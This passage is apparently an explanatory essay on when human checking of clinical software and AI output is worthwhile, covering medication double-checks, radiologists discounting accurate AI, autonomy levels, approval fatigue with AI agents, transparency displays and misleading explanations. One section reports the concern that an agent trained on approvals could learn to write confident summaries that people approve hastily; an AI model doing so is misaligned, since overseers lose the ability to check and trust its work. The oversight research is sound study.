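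Few errors are that deadly, though. If 1 in 10,000 uncaught errors killed a patient, the average loss from deaths would be 500 minutes per uncaught error, the same as in the letter example, and checking would still not be worth the time at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 100 uncaught errors killed a patient, each check would save 35 minutes and easily be worth the time.

Often nobody knows p, especially when the software is new, but p × d is the rate at which checkers find errors, which a hospital can measure. The letter check is worth doing if nurses find more than one error in every 250 letters. If they check 750 letters and find none, the hospital can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 250. This takes 25 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on deciding whether to continue. Finding no errors could mean either that the letters are accurate or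 that the nurses are poor at spotting errors, so the hospital would also need to test the nurses with planted errors.

An error rate can also change over time, for example after a software update or when the hospital starts to see different patients. Checking a random sample helps, but a small sample reveals the change slowly. If the hospital sends 1,000 letters a week and nurses check 1 in 20, checking takes 100 minutes a week. If the error rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, they would find an error about every three weeks instead of every seven months. In three weeks, the system would write about 30 wrong letters. That might be tolerable for letters but not for orders of dangerous drugs.

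Checks may also keep the overseer's skills from fading. In the failing example, this benefit would change the answer only if it were worth more than 1.65 minutes per check. That is plausible if the overseer works out the right medicines from the patient's record, but not if they just glance at a finished list. Regular practice without the software would probably preserve more skill per minute.

### Students who checked nearly every alarm

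Students in experiments by Manzey and colleagues mostly checked alarms when they could, even when 90 percent were false. The researchers call this "over-checking", and we can roughly test that description using the experiments' scoring. With 10 percent of alarms true, the system raised about 42 alarms per 100 containers, of which about four were true. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so checking every alarm earned about 17 points more than ignoring them all. But in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check completed about 14 fewer arithmetic orders than students in the earlier experiment who could not, losing about 21 points.

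The students over-checked slightly when 10 percent of alarms were true. At 30 percent, checking every alarm would have gained about 56 points over ignoring them all, so checking was clearly worthwhile.

When the alarms were most reliable, with 90 percent of them true, students often acted on them without checking, although the chance of a wrong decision was again 10 percent and the penalty was the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to accept an error made by following a system than one made by ignoring it. The students may also have felt that missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse than responding to a false alarm, regardless of the scoring.

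Students also checked some containers when the system was silent. They almost never did so when silence was correct 98 percent of the time, but when it was correct 93 percent of the time, they checked about 40 percent of these containers. Students who had a third task checked only about 9 percent at the 93 percent level.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey studied likelihood alarms as a possible remedy. These alarms give different signals for more and less certain warnings, so operators can act on the near-certain ones and check only the doubtful ones.

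### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, draws on a study by Westbrook and colleagues, who observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required the second nurse to check most doses independently, without hearing the expected answer from the first. Nurses did this for only 1 percent of those doses. For more than 92 percent, they made a "primed" check, in which the first nurse shared details such as the drug's name.

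These checks seemed to make almost no difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without a complete one. The count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of the errors were probably minor. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. In terms of the rule, p was very high, but the check still seemed to fail because d was close to zero.

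The result is uncertain because only 231 of the doses that required a double-check lacked a complete one. The data can't rule out that checking cut the odds of an error by about a third. Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when policy didn't require it. These had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses where the check was optional and nurses didn't do it. Nearly all of these optional checks were primed too. Perhaps they worked better than the required checks because nurses asked for them when in doubt.

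Nurses' estimates of p affect how they check. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is usually a good guess, but a dangerous one if the child's kidneys have begun to fail since Wednesday. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check.

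Defenders of double-checking reply that most studies tested it when it was done badly. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out that six of the 13 studies in an earlier review measured only whether nurses made the checks, not whether errors fell. Most of the studies also did not distinguish independent checks from primed ones. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-check. Double-checking improved detection, but two-thirds of the pairs assigned to it still missed the errors.

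A sensible compromise is to do fewer double-checks properly. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that double-checking the preparation of only high-alert drugs, those most dangerous if misused, detected errors better than double-checking every drug. Units that limit their checks may differ in other ways, but the result fits the rule because these drugs have the largest L.

### Why two checkers can each relax

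If two people each catch 70 percent of errors independently, together they miss only 9 percent. But a nurse preparing a dose may take less care because a colleague will check it, and the colleague may check less closely, assuming the first nurse was careful. If each then catches only 45 percent, the pair misses about 30 percent, the same as one careful person working alone. They do even worse when the second nurse sees the first one's answer before checking, because the second nurse tends to repeat the first one's mistake.

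A second check, even a careful one, has fewer errors to find. In the letter example with 1 error in 100, the first nurse leaves about 3 errors in 1,000 letters. A second independent check would take 2 minutes and save only about 1 minute on average, so it would not be worth doing, although the first check is.

The same thing can happen between developers and doctors. A developer may release a less accurate tool because a doctor will review its output, while the doctor assumes the developer has tested the tool thoroughly.

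### Radiologists who discount accurate AI

Checking can also do harm when the checker overrules good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various abnormalities were. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average.

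The radiologists responded too weakly to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined its estimate with their own reading. Correctly combining the two means giving each a weight of 1, after allowing for any overlap between them. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20 percent likely, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. The probability should rise to 69 percent, but a radiologist with these weights would put it at about 34 percent.

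Radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This counts the shared evidence twice and can move their judgment in the wrong direction. The advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made their readings worse when it was unsure. This helps to reconcile these results with the mammography experiment, where radiologists often followed wrong advice, because people can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it when they shouldn't.

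Agarwal and colleagues then made a calculation much like the checking rule, with $10 as the cost of a radiologist's reading. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the best policy left almost every case to the AI. Even if a miss was extremely costly, the policy used radiologists in only 51 percent of cases, and mostly had them read without seeing the AI's estimate. In the remaining cases, paying for a radiologist's reading would have made the decision worse.

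A hospital shouldn't adopt this policy directly. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists rather than patient outcomes, and the policy applied to one abnormality at a time. The participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They also did better when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. However, the AI was a classifier published in 2019, and a better one would strengthen the argument for leaving cases to it.

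Some radiologists use AI better than others. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analysed data from the same radiologists and found that, among those of similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. They probably had a better idea of when they needed help.

Experience may reduce this under-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 percent. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Patient deaths did not change noticeably, which is mildly reassuring. But even after years of use, some radiologists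 rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, at least one group was using the AI badly.

### Software that prepares orders

Clinical software increasingly prepares actions as well as recommending them. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of autonomy. The sepsis examples here are invented.

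| Level | Role of the software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the latest test results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends an antibiotic |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the antibiotic order for a doctor to confirm |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Orders a repeat blood test by itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts tests and treatment over several days |

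At A2, a clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the order goes out, while at A3 the software can act without it. The levels apply to a particular task and action, so one product can be at A3 for blood tests and A2 for antibiotics.

Moving from A1 to A2 changes what happens when a doctor isn't paying attention. A doctor who ignores a recommendation at A1 orders nothing, but one who clicks without reading at A2 may send a wrong order.

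The checking rule can help decide which actions should stay at A2. Suppose 1 in 100 repeat blood tests is unnecessary and wastes 20 minutes. A half-minute check that catches 70 percent of these saves an average of 0.14 minutes per test, less than the check takes, so the test is a candidate for A3. Now suppose 1 in 200 prepared orders for a blood thinner is wrong, with an average loss equivalent to 5,000 minutes. A three-minute check with the same catch rate saves an average of 17.5 minutes per order, which supports keeping these orders at A2.

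But a six-second glance that catches 10 percent of the wrong orders also passes, because it saves 2.5 minutes and takes 0.1. Its net saving is only 2.4 minutes, compared with 14.5 for the proper check. A hospital therefore has to compare the possible checks, since one that catches few errors can pass because it is quick.

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes two ways in which clinicians currently review AI output. They either see it from the beginning or assess the case themselves first. Assessing the case first is much closer to an independent double-check, but it saves the clinician little time, so it is hard to justify for routine orders.

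#### How approvals become routine

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) examines this problem in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often ask the user for permission. Each request interrupts work that users want to finish, and the agent produces plans and records faster than they can read them. After many harmless requests, users start to approve by habit and rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. This "approval fatigue" resembles alarm fatigue, except that tired users approve the requests instead of ignoring them.

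Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals could also make later systems harder to oversee. If developers use each approval as a sign of success in training, an agent may learn to write confident summaries that people approve quickly. This risk is plausible, but they did not measure it.

Having a person review fewer requests can prevent more harm. Suppose an automated agent sends a doctor 100 requests for approval a day, and ten of them carry 80 percent of the expected harm. If the doctor hurries through all 100 and catches 10 percent of the errors, that prevents about 10 percent of the harm. If the doctor reviews only those ten and catches 70 percent of their errors, that prevents 56 percent. This works only if someone can tell beforehand which requests are risky.

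Several remedies proposed by Mitchell and colleagues fit the rule well. Requiring explicit verification only for consequential actions limits checks to cases with a large L. Reviewing related actions together can lower c. Planting known errors measures d, and managers can also watch for approvals that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Such monitoring is workplace surveillance, however, and clinicians may learn to wait a few seconds before clicking.

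### The case for keeping approvals

The best reason to keep approvals is that the probability of an error, p, is hardest to estimate when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release will miss some failures. An average loss per error also hides the risk that software will repeat one mistake across hundreds of patients before anyone notices, whereas a doctor reviewing individual orders might stop it after the first few.

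Clinicians may also know things that the software does not. Hart saw the dialysis catheter, and Agarwal's radiologists did better with the clinical history. A doctor about to give a drug that can't be taken back once given should have a chance to use such knowledge, even if most approvals change nothing.

More accurate software lowers p and should eventually remove the need for many approvals, but a hospital needs evidence for each action that approval is no longer necessary. Mitchell and colleagues argue that whether better AI will make this oversight unnecessary depends on future advances, and that users' ratings are a poor substitute for oversight because people often prefer fluent and agreeable output. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

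None of these reasons justifies an approval step if people approve without reading. If doctors miss most of the planted errors in a test, their approvals do little to protect patients, though they still record who was responsible. The hospital should then redesign the check or ask for fewer approvals, and it shouldn't accept a less accurate tool on the grounds that a doctor signs every order.

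## What pilots and plant operators gain from explanations

If doctors approve a machine's orders without reading them, a hospital can try explaining each order better. A good explanation makes checking quicker or errors easier to spot, and either can make a check worth the time it takes. Many explanations do neither, because they describe how the machine reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right.

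### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. Their example is software that reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze themselves. If the software also draws its route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the software worked, because a route is just as easy to check if the software guessed it.

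Now suppose the software names the nearest of three exits and draws the route to it. The drawing doesn't show whether another exit is nearer, even though it looks as helpful as the other one. Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest routes to all three exits.

Researchers collected 29 tests in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. In five tests, the explanations clearly helped the person and the AI together do better than either did alone. These were also the only tests in which the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In three others, the pair also did better than either alone, but they did so even when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, without an explanation.

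Most of the unsuccessful explanations listed or highlighted the information that had influenced the AI most. This can mislead people when the AI has a plausible reason for a wrong answer. For example, it might call a film review positive and highlight the enthusiastic opening, although the reviewer later says the film was terrible. The AI may also give a bad reason for a right answer, and the person then either rejects the answer or has to work it out from scratch. Highlighting helps mainly when it exposes an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung.

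Fok and Weld's tally is suggestive, but they decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were published, so the results could have influenced their decisions. Beating both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard. Where a human has to make the decision, an explanation that helps them catch more errors is useful even if the AI alone would have done better.

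In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) attribute the pattern to effort. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from it. So if using an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, people have no more reason to check than they would without it and will accept as many wrong answers. Their maze experiments, which highlighted the route, are among the five successes in Fok and Weld's collection.

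#### What an explanation does to the checking rule

A check is worth doing when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance of an error, d is the share of errors the check catches, L is the time lost to an uncaught error, and c is the time the check takes. In the earlier example of software that writes medicine lists in letters to family doctors, 1 letter in 1,000 was wrong, and a two-minute check saved only 0.35 minutes. Suppose the software now links each medicine to its source entry in the patient's record, so that the nurse can check a letter in half a minute and catches 90 percent of errors instead of 70. The check then saves 0.001 × 0.9 × 500 = 0.45 minutes, which is still slightly less than the time it takes.

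The links make a difference for riskier letters. With them, a check breaks even when 1 letter in 900 is wrong, rather than about 1 in 175. If 1 letter in 300 is wrong for patients whose medicines have just changed, a check with links takes half a minute and saves 1.5 minutes, so it is clearly worthwhile. A check without links takes two minutes and would not be worthwhile for the same letters.

But the risk of the case can matter more than the explanation. If a letter includes a blood thinner and an uncaught error means 5,000 lost minutes instead of 500, even the slow check without links saves 3.5 minutes. A hospital that can't afford to build the links could therefore get much of the benefit by choosing which letters to check.

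The links also have the same weakness as the drawing of one route to one exit. They show where each listed medicine came from, but not whether the software left one out. To catch omissions, the nurse would need to see the full list from the record beside the letter. If most errors are omissions, the links might barely raise d.

### The three levels of transparency

Engineers who design displays for operators usually think about what a person needs to know about a machine, not about how to verify one answer. Much of their research uses the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model introduced earlier, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people first perceive what is around them, then understand what it means and then predict what will happen next. Bhaskara (2017),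 in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes how an experiment with unmanned vehicles displayed the model's three levels:

| Level | What the operator sees | Display in the vehicle experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goals and proposed action | A basic plan, such as which area to search |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind it | How speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities affected the choice |
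| 3 | The predicted result and how uncertain it is | A note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed |

Operators don't always need all three. Chen and colleagues noted that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its expected result, which fits the NTSB's advice on pilots in an emergency.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants direct several unmanned vehicles while software recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative for each mission. Participants completed eight missions with the basic plan alone, eight with reasons added, and eight with both reasons and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

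Participants accepted correct recommendations about 76 percent of the time when they saw only the basic plan, 87 percent when they also saw reasons, and 89 percent when they saw uncertainty as well, so most of the gain came from the reasons. The extra information did not increase their response time or workload.

The reasons probably helped because participants had information that the software lacked. If the software recommended a plan for its speed but the commander cared more about something else, the participant could see the mismatch. A statement of uncertainty about fog would not reveal this, because the software can only estimate uncertainty about factors it takes into account. Hart was in a similar position with the dialysis catheter. A list of the factors the sepsis software used could at least have shown the charge nurse that kidney function wasn't among them.

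The error rate in this experiment was very high, so participants had good reason to read the explanations. An operator whose software is wrong once a month may stop reading them, just as people with reliable automation stop looking at their gauges.

Researchers running such experiments usually count accepting a wrong answer as over-reliance. Fok and Weld point out that if a person is right 60 percent of the time and the AI 99.999 percent, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would rather judge whether people relied on whichever was more likely to be right. The usual scoring is fair to Mercado's participants, who had the information they needed to reject the bad plans, but it could be quite unfair to a nurse who had no way of knowing that a risk score was wrong.

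#### When more information stops helping

Bhaskara reviewed five early experiments on transparency and found that reasons generally improved performance, but further information sometimes made it worse. In one experiment, participants guided a convoy and received messages recommending a change of route. Some messages also gave a reason, such as dense fog, and others gave the reason and said the report was an hour old. Giving a reason improved decisions slightly, but adding the report's age didn't improve them further. The age seems to have created ambiguity, since participants could not tell whether an hour-old report of fog was still accurate.

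This seems to slightly undervalue the report's age, which a careful overseer should want to know. The problem may be that it raised a doubt participants had no way to settle. A current weather reading would have been more useful than the report's age or a longer explanation of the software's reasoning.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that more transparency helped people use automation accurately, but that letting them choose the level of transparency made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

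### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Few of these experiments tested people who do this work professionally. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) is an important exception. It reports three experiments in which licensed nuclear operating crews ran a simulated power plant.

In the first two experiments, the automation consisted of many small functions, such as controllers and automatic protections, each acting on part of the plant. The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant equipment, and crews also got spoken messages and screens for monitoring the controllers in detail. Crews with these displays responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations and reported a lower workload. In the second experiment, they also rated their awareness of the situation higher when the messages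 gave the cause of an equipment failure as well as what had failed.

The third experiment gave a single automated system control of the whole plant during a start-up. Separate screens showed which step it was carrying out, what it had already done and what it would do next. Crews with these screens did no better at reaching their goals than crews without them, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant and did fewer checks.

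The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* suggests that the crews had to follow both the plant and the automated system, and that the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. The earlier experiments also had some separate screens, so these can't be the whole explanation. Most of the information in those experiments concerned equipment the crews were already operating, whereas in the start-up it concerned the progress of a system doing the work for them. Knowing that the system has reached step 14 doesn't tell an operator whether a valve has actually closed.

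Detailed activity logs may not make AI agents easy to supervise. A log gives the overseer the agent's account of what it has done. To check that account, the overseer has to look at the plant or the patient, and reading the log leaves less time for that.

Sometimes the best display may show nothing. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) gives the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects a skidding car and saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers would gain little from an explanation during a skid. Boeing treated MCAS on the 737 MAX in much the same way, as a system that would run in the background without pilots having to think about it. Boeing considered a light for MCAS failure, but later merged it with another system's failure indicator.

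A designer can reasonably hide automation from operators only if nobody expects them to take over when it fails. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to recognise the problem and take over if MCAS failed, so they needed to know that MCAS existed and what it was doing.

### Why the results differ

The systematic review covered 17 experiments. In six, people responded to a system's proposals; in five, they supervised the system and stepped in when necessary; and in the other six, they only monitored it. The review's clearest findings on accuracy come from the experiments with proposals. Several found that people with more information were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones, some found no difference, and none found that accuracy fell.

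Response times were more mixed. In the experiments with proposals, more information made people faster in two, slower in one, and neither faster nor slower in another. An explanation takes time to read but can save time spent looking things up, so either result is plausible.

Only two of the 17 experiments found that workload increased. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they reported more physical effort, which the researchers attributed to extra reading. Participants usually supervised only one system, though, while a nurse may have a dozen patients and several kinds of software.

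In one experiment, airline pilots worked as ground operators who had to find alternative landing sites for aircraft. Software recommended diversions, and pilots who saw more information about these recommendations did less to verify them. The display may have already held the facts they needed, or the reasons may have simply reassured them. Researchers can't determine which by counting checks. They would have to include wrong recommendations and see whether the pilots still caught them.

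Trust is even harder to interpret. Bhaskara notes that Mercado's participants trusted the software more only when it also displayed its uncertainty. In another experiment, reasons increased trust but adding uncertainty didn't increase it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports the same result. Past errors matter too. According to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, people who saw a robot make a mistake continued to rate it as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes.

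An overseer should trust a bad system less, so more trust isn't necessarily an improvement. A popular display also isn't necessarily the most useful one. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated another display for unmanned vehicles and found that showing uncertainty improved operators' performance but seemed to make the display less usable. A hospital that chose its software by asking staff which screen they preferred could easily pick the worse one.

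Some of the disagreement comes from research methods. Skraaning and colleagues complain that researchers put different information at the same level of the transparency model, so two experiments on "level 2" may have tested different things. They call the evidence for the model "fickle" and too weak to validate it. In one experiment in the review, transparency improved participants' scores on quizzes about the situation, but not their ratings of their own awareness. Participants who could only monitor a system also had little chance to show that an explanation had improved their decisions.

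Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or members of the public. Four used people with relevant experience: two tested ordinary car drivers, and the other two tested nuclear crews and airline pilots. The results from nuclear crews suggest that professionals can gain a lot from seeing what automation is doing to equipment they already understand, but those results give little reason to expect the same gain from an AI agent's running commentary.

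### Alarms that state how likely they are to be true

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the score is just over the threshold or far above it. The likelihood alarms that Wiczorek and Manzey studied add a very short explanation by signalling how certain the warning is. This helps the overseer decide which alarm to check first, though it doesn't tell them why an alarm sounded.

The invented sepsis tool shows how much this can help. Suppose that, for the same 1,000 patients, it gives a red alarm for scores above the high threshold and an amber one for scores between the middle and high thresholds:

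| Alarm | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 30 | 29% |
| Amber | 4 | 68 | 6% |
| Both together | 16 | 98 | 14% |

A nurse who answers the red alarms first will find 12 of the 16 septic patients in 42 checks, whereas 42 checks in random order would find about six. This could be very valuable on a busy night when nobody can get to every patient quickly, even though the tool is no better at recognising sepsis than before.

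The amber alarms are the weak point, because busy people may ignore alarms that are rarely true, as Manzey's students did. If nurses treat amber as "ignore", they miss four septic patients, just as if the hospital had raised the threshold. Even a 6 percent chance of sepsis justifies a quick look, so the hospital would have to make clear that amber means "check later" and give staff enough time to check.

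The stated likelihood also has to be right for the place where people use it. On a ward where 10 percent of patients had sepsis instead of 2 percent, almost 70 percent of the same red alarms would be true. Printing "29 percent" on the alarm would badly mislead staff there. Hospitals would need to calculate the figures from their own patients and update them when the mix of patients changes.

### Leaving out what the operator already knows

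Explaining one problem also leaves less time to explain others. An assistant that spends three seconds describing a problem the operator expected may have no time to mention one the operator has missed. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether an assistant could help people more by leaving out what they already knew.

The researchers recruited 120 people online and analysed the results of 114. Each participant monitored four simulated drones on a grid of 24 changing numbers, such as battery level, altitude and wind speed, and had to click on any number that became critical. Nothing flashed or changed colour. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. The researchers told participants beforehand about most of the problems in ten scenes and only a few in the other ten.

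A voice assistant helped in every scene. For 56 participants, it described problems in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose until time ran out. It filled any short gap at the end with a beep. For the other 58, a planner chose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail, based on what participants had learned in the briefing. If they already expected drone 3's battery to fail, the assistant might say only "battery low". Full alerts lasted 2.8 seconds on average and shortened ones 1.7 seconds.

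| Problems that participants caught | With the planner | With full alerts in order |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| In scenes with few problems briefed | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| In scenes with most problems briefed | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems that arose late in a scene | 89.5% | 47.3% |

The overall gain of 7.3 percentage points was statistically significant, and participants did not achieve it simply by clicking on more numbers. In scenes where participants had been briefed on few of the problems, the planner also cut the typical time to catch a problem by about half a second. When participants already knew about most of the problems, the differences in detection and speed could be due to chance.

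People coped well with the shortened alerts. Their first click was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent if they had relied only on the words. By the end of the scene, they had found a correct number after 95.3 percent of shortened alerts and 97.9 percent of full ones, so shortening slightly reduced accuracy. With shortened alerts, they reached the right number about half a second sooner after the alert began, but 0.6 seconds later after it ended, probably because they had to work out the missing part.

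But the shortened wording may not explain much of the overall benefit. The planner helped most in scenes where participants had been briefed on few problems, and in seven of those ten scenes it shortened none of its spoken descriptions. It did better there because it chose different problems to describe. In one scene, participants knew that drone 1's battery would fail, but not that drone 2 would have a no-fly zone problem and a distance problem. The ordinary assistant described the battery and the no-fly zone, and then had time only for a beep. The planner skipped the battery and described both of drone 2's problems.

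Across all scenes, the planner alerted participants to 94 percent of the problems missing from their briefing, compared with 38 percent for the ordinary assistant. It also reserved time for late problems and mentioned 83 percent of them, while the ordinary assistant mentioned none. Late problems made up less than a tenth of the total but accounted for about half of the planner's advantage. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the choice, timing and wording of alerts together, so they can't say how much each contributed.

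Participants rated the planner helpful in 93 percent of scenes and the ordinary assistant in 84 percent. They did not report significantly more mental effort or frustration with the planner, although one said that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down". When the researchers asked afterwards which numbers had become critical, the two groups did about equally well overall. The planner helped people act in time but did not improve their understanding of what had happened, which could be a problem for a nurse handing over to the next shift.

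The planner's task was also easier than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers had written the briefings and the planner had an exact record of what participants had been told. Participants usually still remembered it a few seconds later. Hospital software would have to estimate what a nurse knows. If it left out a patient's failing kidneys because they were mentioned in the handover notes, a nurse who hadn't read the notes might miss the one fact she needed. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to shortened alerts after months of work.

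Every spoken alert was also true, so participants never had to decide whether the assistant was wrong. The experiment therefore didn't test whether shorter messages make people better or worse at catching bad advice. Leaving the drone's number out of an alert is harmless if the operator can find the failing battery on the screen, but leaving the reasons out of a recommendation could be much more dangerous, because the operator may need them to notice that the machine has missed something.

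## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Doctors usually can't check a software diagnosis of pneumonia against a number on a screen, as a drone operator can with a "battery low" warning, so they depend more on the software's explanation. In most experiments, explanations have helped only a little. They have often made clinicians slightly more accurate when the software was right, but have seldom helped them notice when it was wrong.

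### Five common forms

Clinical tools mostly explain an output in one of these ways:

| Form | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colours over the parts of an image that most affected the output | Whether those parts matter for the diagnosis | Whether the model read them correctly |
| Feature list | The measurements that most raised or lowered a score | Whether they are accurate, current and relevant | Facts the model never received |
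| Similar cases | Earlier images with the diagnosis the model chose | Whether this patient's image looks like them | Equally similar images with another diagnosis |
| Confidence score | How likely the output is to be right | Nothing about this patient, but it suggests how carefully to look | Why the model might be wrong |
| Written reasons | A paragraph supporting the diagnosis | Whether the patient has the signs it mentions | Signs that point to another diagnosis |

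Some tools also mark the suspected abnormality itself on an image. These marks are easy to confuse with a heat map, but they give the clinician much more to check. A radiologist can look at a suspected bleed marked on a brain scan and decide whether it is blood, whereas a heat map that colours half a lung shows only that something there affected the score.

A feature list can reveal that a model relies on something odd. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital, partly from whether a priest had visited. The visit predicts death well, mostly because people call a priest when they already expect a death. If visiting habits changed, the predictions could go wrong. Developers who notice this can remove the feature before releasing the tool. A doctor who sees "priest's visit" at the top of the list at least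 learns that the score adds little to what the staff already believe.

### Why a convincing explanation may be the wrong one

Most heat maps and feature lists come from a second calculation, which estimates how much each part of an image or each measurement affected the output. Two methods can give different estimates for the same model and the same score. If a patient's heart rate and breathing rate rise together, for example, one method may attribute a high score mainly to the heart rate and another to the breathing rate.

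*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Australian software that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger a hospital's early warning system. The prediction was correct, but two methods of explaining it produced different lists of the three main factors. The vital sign that triggered the alarm was first on one list and missing from the other.

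Written reasons can be even further from the model's workings. In a study of skin images by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, one model classified each image and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons. GPT-4V could describe the image but had no information about how the first model reached its answer. In one case, the first model misclassified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The written reasons included a mismatch between the mole's two halves, which is a standard warning sign. A reader who checked the image for that sign could easily have thought it was there.

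An explanation that misdescribes how the model works can still help a clinician who is able to check the reasons it gives. But reasons written to fit a diagnosis can be produced for a wrong diagnosis too, and they may sound just as convincing. Developers looking for hidden bias need explanations that describe the model accurately, because an inaccurate one could hide the bias.

### Heat maps and biased models

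Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice a bad model when the explanation made its fault obvious. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online experiment. Each participant saw nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases had no AI input, six included an AI model's predictions, and one included the opinion of an imaginary colleague.

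Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Without AI, participants were right 73 percent of the time, and the predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| AI model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
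|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Most of that harm came from participants diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

This result is discouraging because the researchers had made the model's bias easy to spot in the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray on which the biased model highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, and little of the lungs. Fok and Weld thought highlighting would help mainly with mistakes this obvious.

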